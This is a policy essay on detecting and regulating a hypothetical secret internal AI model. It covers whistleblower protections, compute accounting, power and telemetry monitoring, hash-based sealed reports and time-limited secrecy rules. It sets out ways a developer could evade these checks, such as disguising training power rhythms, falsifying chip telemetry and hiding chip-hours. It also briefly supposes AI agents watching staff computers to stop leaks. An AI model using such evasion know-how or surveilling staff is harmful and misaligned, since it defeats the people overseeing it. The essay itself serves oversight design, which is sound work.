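All private oversight of Model X depends on its developer reporting the model, and Kwon and Casper explain why a regulator can't easily get around this. A regulator normally works out whether a law covers an activity, then demands documents, then checks whether the company complied. But the facts that settle whether the law covers an internal model, such as how much computing power its training used, are inside the company, and the regulator can't demand them until it has shown that the law applies. Customers, reviewers and rivals talk about a product on the market, but Kwon and Casper think an internal model produces no such signals, so insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations.

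This circular problem is worst with a company nobody has heard of. Regulators already know that Model X's developer is a large AI company, and a law could require the company to list its internal models on fixed dates, even if nobody suspects anything. The regulator would still need a way to detect a false list. Kwon and Casper are a little too pessimistic about signals of unreported models, since internal models use chips and electricity, produce results and occasionally leak. But several of these signals reveal a model's training much better than its use, and Model X finished training two weeks before its 100 days began.

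### What employees know

Employees can reveal an unreported model's name, when staff got it and what it does, which the other signals only indicate indirectly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people. Researchers and executives would know about an undeclared model, and the staff who run the data centers might too.

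Baker and colleagues suggest that companies routinely send relevant employees to an office run by the inspectors. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the company couldn't tell who had reported something. Employees could also read the parts of the company's declaration that concern their own work and say whether those parts are accurate. For example, if the developer declared on March 1 that its staff use only two models, both already announced, an engineer who had used a third since February 1 would see the error.

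A company could make employees less likely to reveal a model by telling few people about it and choosing loyal ones. That would be hard with Model X, which is open to all research and engineering staff. It would be easier if a dozen people used the model to direct thousands of AI agents, because there would be fewer human witnesses and the agents could watch staff computers for leaks. Employees may therefore become a weaker source of information as internal models do more of the work.

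Employees can also be wrong. One might mistake a new version of an announced model for a new model, or pass on a rumor from another team. Rewards would bring in more reports, both true and false. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their tips contribute to, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. To limit false claims, Baker and colleagues propose paying only after someone has independently confirmed the report.

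### May an employee reveal that a model exists?

An employee who told a journalist about Model X would probably have no legal protection. Most employment contracts at AI companies forbid such disclosures, and the company could argue that the model's existence is a trade secret. Telling the authorities is safer, but how safe depends on the employee's job and state, and on what else they report.

California has the most specific rules. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the act protects all employees who report violations of its requirements. For catastrophic risks that involve no violation, it protects only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI finds it unclear who qualifies. The rules apply only to employment contracts under California law, so the developer's staff in Ireland may have to rely on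 other laws. The act does not protect contractors, because legislators removed them from the bill, according to the California State Assembly.

The definition of catastrophic risk helps cover internal models because it includes risks from developing, storing or using a model as well as from deploying it, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025). However, Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) says covered employees may tell only the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives the companies' summaries of risk from internal use.

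Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these reports. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. For Model X, the board might receive these reports only once in the 100 days.

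New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, as Davis Polk notes. Legislators removed them from the original bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Employees in New York can still use the state's general whistleblower law. It protects people who tell a supervisor or public body about something they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

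U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. The bill would ban employers nationwide from discriminating against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations, but neither term obviously covers a model that is merely secret. Grassley says AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourages current and former employees from speaking up, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Existing federal law already protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against investors, and the immunity that lets auditors report suspected violations to officials also covers employees.

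The table applies these rules to staff in California.

| What the employee does | Does SB 53 protect them? |
|---|---|
| Day 10: an engineer tells a newspaper that Model X exists | No |
| Day 10: an engineer tells the attorney general that Model X exists, and nothing more | Probably not, because keeping the model secret breaks no law |
| Day 20: a safety tester tells the attorney general that Model X could cause a catastrophe because nobody monitors it | Yes, if the tester has reasonable cause to believe it |
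| Day 20: a contractor makes the same report | No |
| Day 90: any employee tells the attorney general that the company left its assessment of Model X out of the summary due on April 30 | Yes, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe it |

The law protects employees least when they report only that a secret model exists, which is the first thing overseers need to know. A duty to declare every internal model to a regulator would largely solve this, because hiding a model would be a violation that any employee could report. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also proposes secure channels, some anonymous, for reporting that a secret AI project exists.

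### Accounting for computing power

An auditor can also calculate how much computing a company's chips could have done and compare it with what the company says they did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how this could prove that no large training run took place at a data center, if verified jobs and idle time account for all of its capacity and none of the jobs contributed to such a run.

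Suppose the developer of Model X has 100,000 AI chips, and an auditor examines the 100 days from February 1. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, so the company has 100,000 × 2,400 = 240 million chip-hours available in that period.

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Declared training | 100 million |
| Answering customers | 80 million |
| Declared experiments and staff use | 30 million |
| Idle time and repairs | 18 million |
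| **Unexplained** | **12 million** |
| **Total** | **240 million** |

Twelve million unexplained chip-hours are too few to train a model from scratch with 10^26 operations. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, such a training run takes about 70 million chip-hours, roughly six times as many. But the auditor has to keep a running total, because a company that hid 12 million chip-hours in every 100-day period could finish the run in about 19 months. The company could also use the hidden hours to train an existing model further, which can take far less computing than starting again.

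Hidden use is much harder to rule out. Twelve million chip-hours are enough to keep 5,000 chips busy day and night. If one copy of Model X needs eight chips, the company could run 625 copies, each answering many requests at once. Even ten copies could be useful to a small research team, and they would use only 192,000 chip-hours, or 0.08% of the total, which is too small a share for any realistic audit to detect. An auditor might reasonably ask questions about a remainder above 1% and treat one near 30% as a sign of a hidden training run, but a remainder of zero wouldn't show that Model X doesn't exist.

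The figures for declared work are also uncertain. Baker and colleagues note that chips can use anywhere from under 1% to around 90% of their theoretical capacity, depending on the job and the hardware. If the 100 million chip-hours of declared training were a single run of 10^26 operations, the chips would have achieved only 28% of their capacity. An auditor who thinks 40% is normal would accept only 70 million of those chip-hours, and the unexplained remainder would grow from 12 million to 42 million. The extra 30 million would be a false alarm if the company's engineers were just inefficient, but otherwise it would be hidden use that an auditor who accepted the 28% would miss.

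Part of a gap between the computation a company declares and what its chips performed can have an innocent explanation, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives the example of a company that declares 10^25 operations when its chips did 1.5 × 10^25. A dishonest company could also inflate its declared total by listing the same job twice or including calculations it never ran. To catch this, auditors can look for duplicates and rerun random samples of the declared work.

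Even a perfect account could conceal Model X, because the hours that staff spend on it would correctly appear as "staff use" and the table doesn't identify which model they used. The auditor would need job records that list the model used for each task. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report the share of computing for internal AI use that goes to their internal models, averaged over a month. A jump in that share in February would be a good reason to ask about a new model.

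The auditor also has to know about all the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Satellites reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 leading chips, but may miss smaller sites. The 80 chips that run ten copies of Model X would draw less than a hundredth of that power.

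Payments may be easier to trace than buildings. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests using financial intelligence to detect chip rentals and hiring. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) proposes that officials audit organizations suspected of undisclosed purchases, much as they catch people who split bank transactions to stay below a reporting limit. Tracing payments would help most against an unknown developer. It would help less with Model X's developer, which buys so many chips openly that it has little need for secret ones.

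### What electricity use can show

An inspector who doesn't trust the company's records could put a meter on a data center's power supply. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, five minutes of readings was enough to detect at least 96% of training runs that nobody tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

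They also tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The most effective one hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of the runs. In a small training experiment, this disguise required 93% more computing to get an equally good model. If that holds for frontier models, hiding a large run would be very expensive.

The method hasn't been tested in a real data center with many chips, and it detects a regular cycle in power use that some other jobs also have. Equipment that smooths a site's power use could hide this cycle unless the inspector put the meter closer to the chips. Model X presents a more basic problem. Its developer is already known to train models, so detecting training would be informative only at a site where the company had declared no training, or during an agreed pause. Once Model X is trained, power readings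 would do little to reveal its internal use, because answering an engineer's question uses power in much the same way as answering a customer's.

Power readings are also a poor measure of how much computing a chip did, because the energy each calculation needs depends on choices the company makes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied Nvidia's A100 chip in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. In the worst case, power readings couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do if it spent the whole period on the declared kind of calculation. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs faster. The 116% is an upper limit, but the researchers hid 41% in a real test.

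With every extra check they considered, the limit fell to 5.9%. One of those checks requires knowing the chips' clock speed, which outsiders cannot yet reliably observe. If 5.9% also applied to the 100,000 chips in the example, it would equal about 14 million chip-hours at full speed, more than the unexplained remainder.

Readings from the chips contain more detail. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine standard measurements, such as temperature and memory use, to tell training from other work. Their program was right 98.2% of the time overall, but only 43% to 87% of the time on the hardest disguised jobs. It also wrongly flagged about 3% of the jobs that weren't training. A company that owns its chips could falsify the readings unless the hardware prevented it. Cloud providers can trust their readings more, because their customers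 don't control the underlying machines. If Model X's developer rented its chips, the provider might notice a large training run without seeing any code or data.

### Surprising results and leaks

A company may publish something that no public model could have produced. Programmers who received an unusual number of good flaw reports in the weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos could have guessed that the company had a new model. An evaluator could test such a guess by checking whether the best public models find the same flaws in the same software.

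Such a test can't prove or rule out the existence of an unreported model. A public model may do much better with more computing power, as o3 did on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and talented employees may have done much of the work. A company can also avoid suspicion by holding back its results or crediting them to staff. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* expects the monitoring of public research to work mainly against rule-breakers who aren't trying to hide. From day 70, Model X's most important work would be writing code for its successor, and outsiders would have nothing from that work to examine until the successor appeared.

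Leaks can be far more specific. The draft that exposed Mythos would have given a regulator enough information to ask when staff had received the model. But leaks usually happen because somebody makes a mistake or gets angry, so they reveal careless companies more often than dangerous ones. They can also be fake, and a company could hide a true leak among false rumors. A regulator should treat a leak as a reason to ask questions, and never treat the absence of leaks as evidence that a company has no undisclosed model.

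### Sealed commitments

None of these signals would reliably reveal Model X within 100 days. A regulator can still make concealment riskier by requiring each company to put its account in writing early, in a form it can't later change. A sealed commitment does this without making the account public. It is a short public code computed from a secret document, and it later proves that nobody altered the document. For Model X it could work as follows:

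1. On March 1 (day 29), the developer writes a report stating that staff began using Model X on February 1 and that tests on February 15 showed exceptional skill at finding software flaws.
2. It adds a long random number and puts the whole text through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns a text of any length into a short code, called a hash. One common function, SHA-256, gives a code of 64 characters.
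3. It publishes the code on a dated list kept by an independent body. The report and the random number stay secret.
4. On September 1, after releasing Model X, it publishes the report and the random number. Anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches the code from March.

If the company had meanwhile changed "February 1" to "March 1", the calculation would give a different code. Nobody has publicly shown how to write a second text with the same SHA-256 code.

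The random number prevents guessing. Without it, a journalist could write out likely sentences, such as "Staff began using a new model on February 1", compute the code for each and look for a match. A 256-bit random number has about 10^77 possible values, far too many to try.

A matching code proves that the report existed by March 1 and has not been changed since, but not that it was true or complete. The developer could have written a false starting date or left out the hacking tests. It could also seal two contradictory reports and later open the more convenient one, or claim to have lost the random number. The rules should therefore allow only one code per company per date, and a regulator or other trusted body should hold a copy of the report and the random number.

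Somebody who knows the facts, such as an auditor inside the company or an employee, should also read the report before the company seals it. Baker and colleagues describe a supervised computer on which employees check the company's claims about their own work. The inspectors would see only a hash, which they could use to confirm that the company had made the same claims elsewhere.

If a code appeared only when a company had a new model, it would reveal that the model existed, just as an auditor's statement would. Every large developer would therefore have to file on the same dates, perhaps the first of each month, even with nothing to report, much as the CIA has to refuse requests even when it has no records. The code would be 64 characters long whether the filing was a ten-page report or a single sentence saying that there is no new model. Companies with nothing to report would also have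 to keep their filings sealed, because if they opened them immediately, everyone could see which companies hadn't opened theirs.

Sealed reports would strengthen an employee's evidence, even if it arrived late. Suppose a developer's sealed report of March 1 said that staff were using no unannounced model, and in June an engineer produced records showing that staff had used Model X since February 1. The regulator could open its copy of the report, and the company couldn't replace that copy with a corrected version or claim to have reported the model all along.

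## Rules that let existence stay secret for a limited time

A sealed report about Model X is useful only if the developer eventually has to open it. A law that allows temporary secrecy must therefore specify how long the secrecy may last and who may extend it. American law already has such rules for some private products. Drug and device companies can hide a product's existence from the public while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knows about it, and the government can order inventors to keep their inventions secret. Some of these rules have firm time limits, but secrecy rarely ends under the rule with the best public record of renewals.

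### New drugs

A company that wants to test a new drug on people first sends the FDA an investigational new drug application. Under section 312.130 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the FDA won't disclose that an application exists unless someone has already publicly disclosed or acknowledged it. The rule has no time limit, so if the company drops the drug without mentioning it publicly, the FDA may never confirm that there was an application.

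The FDA can stay silent because other rules protect the people at risk, so its silence is a weaker precedent for Model X than it seems. Under the FDA's *Investigational New Drug Application (IND)* rules, a company can't begin a trial until its application takes effect, which normally takes 30 days, and the FDA can block the trial. Participants have to give informed consent, so the people who bear most of the risk know about the drug. They can also ask the FDA for any safety report about its use in them. A separate federal law makes companies register most trials beyond the earliest phase on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website, within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. The FDA's silence therefore mostly hides drugs that nobody has taken yet, or that only a small group of volunteers has taken.

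Model X has none of these protections. No regulator cleared it before staff started using it, and no public register lists it. Patients at a hospital whose software it could break into never agreed to that risk.

The drug rules require more publicity when patients can't consent to a study. In some emergency studies, doctors give an experimental treatment to people who can't consent, such as patients in cardiac arrest. Researchers must tell the local community about the study and its risks before it starts, and anyone can request this information as described in section 312.130. Outsiders whom Model X might harm are more like these patients than like volunteers in an ordinary trial, because they haven't agreed to the risk.

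BioCentury's *FDA proposes IND data disclosure* describes a 2001 FDA plan to publish safety data and study protocols for gene therapy and animal-to-human transplants, which could endanger people outside a trial. The FDA feared that patients could infect the public and that researchers could accidentally cause heritable genetic changes, and it thought only public discussion could address these risks. The drug rule still has no exception for such treatments, but the FDA's reasoning applies well to a model that can harm people who have never used it.

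### Medical devices

A company that wants to sell a medical device similar to one already on the market usually sends the FDA a premarket notification. According to eCFR's *Confidentiality of information*, the company can ask the FDA to keep the notification's existence secret for 90 days. It must certify that its plan to sell the device is confidential, that it has taken precautions to keep the plan secret, and that to its knowledge nobody has revealed the plan to outsiders. The FDA must agree that the plan is confidential commercial information, and lying in the certificate is a federal crime.

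If the company later tells outsiders about its plan, it must notify the FDA immediately. Scientists and market analysts count as outsiders, but paid consultants don't, and neither do law and advertising firms that have promised secrecy. Executives therefore can't brief analysts on a device and still expect the FDA to keep it secret from everyone else. A similar rule for AI would be useful because news of a model can move share prices, as the Mythos leak did.

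Secrecy can last much longer than 90 days after filing, because if the FDA asks for more information, the 90 days run from the day it has a complete notification. If a company files on February 1, the FDA asks for more data in March, and the company answers on April 15, the notification could stay secret until July 14, more than five months after filing. However, secrecy must end within 30 days after the FDA finds the device equivalent to an existing one.

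Secrecy about the riskiest medical devices normally ends when the FDA approves them. Until then, the FDA can't reveal that an application for approval exists, unless the application is already public, according to eCFR's *Confidentiality of data and information in a premarket approval application (PMA) file*. eCFR's *Confidentiality of data and information* sets a similar limit for applications to test a device on people. Ending secrecy only at release would be a poor choice for Model X, because the company might never release it.

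### Secrecy orders on inventions

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can impose secrecy on an inventor who doesn't want it. The patent office shows potentially sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and withhold the patent. The inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce. Anyone who willfully breaks the order risks a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.

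A secrecy order lasts at most a year, according to the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*. The patent office must renew it for another year whenever the agency that asked for it determines that the national interest still requires secrecy. The law doesn't limit the number of renewals.

Renewal is nearly automatic. Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the patent office's figures for fiscal years 2020 to 2024:

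| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders lifted | Orders in force at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |

In an average year, about 99.7% of orders stayed in force. In 2021 the government lifted none, so agencies must have renewed every order that came due. The number in force rose from 4,942 in 2006, according to the Federation of American Scientists, to 6,543 in fiscal 2025, according to *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026).

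Most of the orders cover inventions by government employees or contractors, who may not mind the secrecy. Only 76 of the 674 new orders in the table applied to private inventors, and the figures don't show how often agencies renew those. The mildest orders restrict exports but allow other disclosures for legitimate business purposes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

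Some patent secrecy orders end quickly. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) examines patents filed between 1982 and 2000 whose secrecy orders the government later lifted. These orders most often lasted one year and averaged 4.1 years. The average excludes orders still in force, so it understates how long secrecy lasts. One application for a code machine, filed in 1936, stayed secret until 2000, long after the technology was obsolete.

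The agency that wanted secrecy decides whether to continue an order, and it has little reason to let the order end because the inventor bears most of the burden. Inventors can claim compensation, but a House committee called this right "more illusory than real", as Nestor (2026) recounts in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*. Two inventors who sued over an Air Force secrecy order settled for $63,000 in 2015. The list of sensitive technologies is classified, and Nestor adds that inventors may not know why an agency objected, which makes an appeal hard to argue.

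A national emergency can suspend the annual limit on secrecy orders. An order issued during an emergency lasts until six months after the emergency ends. The emergency President Truman declared in 1950 kept secrecy orders in force without annual renewal until 1979.

The act wouldn't let the government hide Model X unless the developer applied for a patent. Even then, an order would cover the invention in the application, such as a training method, and might not stop the company from saying it had a new model.

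### Declassification dates

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, covers the government's own classified information. Officials who classify something must choose a date or event that will end its secrecy. If they can't identify an earlier one, the limit is normally 10 years, or up to 25 for more sensitive information. The Federation of American Scientists highlights the order's principle that "no information may remain classified indefinitely".

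Classified records of lasting historical value are declassified automatically after 25 years unless an agency obtains an exemption. This is a better default than the one for inventions, because an agency has to act to keep a record secret. But presidents can change the deadline. President Clinton first ordered automatic declassification in 1995, and he and President George W. Bush postponed the deadline until the end of 2006.

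Officials also rarely release important records much before they have to. *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026), from the government's Public Interest Declassification Board, describes the board's continuing efforts to get two sets of the 9/11 Commission's records reviewed for release. The commission, which finished its work in 2004, wanted the government to release as much as possible.

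### A rule for Model X

A law for AI companies could combine the FDA's early knowledge of a product with the device rule's certificate and short time limit. It could work as follows:

- On the day staff get a new frontier model, the developer notifies a regulator and gives independent auditors access. It may then keep the model's existence secret from the public for 30 days while it tests the model. It certifies that it hasn't told outsiders, and a false certificate is a crime.
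- The developer can ask for two extensions of 30 days each. It has to show that announcing the model's existence, and not just its abilities, would probably help someone steal or misuse it. It also has to name the work that will reduce this danger and say when it will finish. Competition and embarrassment aren't valid grounds, and neither is a fear that the company can't control the model.
- The regulator decides, and it can't be an agency that wants to use the model. If it hasn't decided when the current period ends, the secrecy ends too.
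- The right to secrecy also ends after a serious incident, when anyone outside the company starts using the model for their own work, or when the company makes a specific public statement about it. It ends before the model starts doing substantial work on its successor.

Every developer could keep the existence of every new frontier model secret for the first 30 days, so silence during that time wouldn't suggest that a model was dangerous. The 30 days would also give the developer time to find out whether it had grounds for an extension. On February 1, for example, nobody knows yet how good Model X is at hacking.

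When secrecy ended, the company would have to publish only a code name and the date staff started using the model. The courts' rules on official acknowledgment similarly treat a secret's existence separately from its contents. Outside evaluators bound to secrecy wouldn't count as users, just as paid consultants don't under the device rule. After a leak, the regulator would have five days to decide whether an announcement could do further harm.

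The table shows how long the developer of Model X could stay silent if the regulator granted everything it asked for.

| Date | What happens | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| February 1 (day 1) | Staff get Model X | Notice to the regulator and access for auditors; public silence allowed |
| February 15 (day 15) | Tests reveal exceptional hacking skill | The company sends the regulator the results |
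| March 2 (day 30) | The first period ends | An extension, or an announcement the next day |
| April 1 (day 60) | The first extension ends | A second extension only if the company has done the work it promised |
| April 11 (day 70) | Model X is due to start writing its successor's code | An announcement before that work begins |
| May 1 (day 90) | The second extension would end | An announcement the next day, if the company has postponed the successor |

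On the company's original schedule, the public would therefore learn of Model X by April 11, a month before day 100. It would probably learn on March 3, because such a large company would struggle to prove that publishing a code name and a date would make theft much more likely. A little-known developer would have a better chance of an extension.

An incident could end the secrecy sooner. If Model X broke into another company's servers on March 12 (day 40), the developer might have to warn that company immediately and announce the model within three days.

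Under the provision on outside use, a company that wanted to keep Model X secret longer might delay giving it to the people who defend hospitals and power grids, because their access would end its right to secrecy. The regulator could make an exception for a few defenders who use the model in confidence. An exception for the dozens of organizations in a program like Project Glasswing would make little sense, because so many people would know the secret.

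### Is 90 days too long?

Ninety days is a long time in AI, though it may suit a medical device that nobody can buy yet. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after giving it to staff, so a simple 90-day limit wouldn't have made the company disclose it any earlier. The America First Policy Institute estimates that undisclosed models are about two months ahead of public ones, which suggests that many would become public before the limit applied. The first 30 days for Mythos would have ended on March 25, the day before Fortune revealed its existence.

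Earlier drafts of the June 2026 executive order on AI asked developers for 90 days of early access to their models, but the final version asks for 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). This period concerns access before release, not secrecy, so it is only loosely comparable to a time limit on secrecy.

If secrecy had to end when a model starts building its successor, the time limit would get shorter as companies move faster, which partly answers the objection. This rule would work alongside the waiting periods that Amodei and Patel propose for such work. But "substantial work" on a successor is hard to define. An engineer might ask Model X to fix one bug in the training code on day 5, and by day 70 the model might be writing much of that code. Auditors could measure the model's share of the new code, or of the computing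 power spent on research, but any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary.

A company could also try to restart the secrecy period by retraining Model X in March and calling it a new model, so versions built on the same main training run should share one starting date. Missing information shouldn't extend the period either, or a developer could gain time by filing an incomplete notice.

### Would extensions become routine?

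The record of secrecy orders gives good reason to expect this. An official who refuses an extension may get the blame if thieves then steal the model, but one who grants an unnecessary extension will probably never hear about it. The regulator would also hear mainly from the company. Auditors with access to Model X could argue for disclosure, but they couldn't consult outside experts without revealing the secret.

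The rule differs from the Invention Secrecy Act in who decides and in what happens if nobody acts. Both differences would help, but the limit of two extensions matters more. A regulator that approved every request could add only 60 days, whereas agencies can renew a secrecy order indefinitely. Congress should put the limit in the statute, without an exception for national emergencies, so that neither the regulator nor the president could raise the limit alone. The regulator could also publish each request and its decision once the secrecy ended, so the public could see whether it ever refused one.

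Classification could still provide a way around the limit. If the NSA used Model X under a contract, officials might classify that work for 10 or even 25 years. The law should let them hide what the agency does with the model but require the developer to announce that its own staff are using it.
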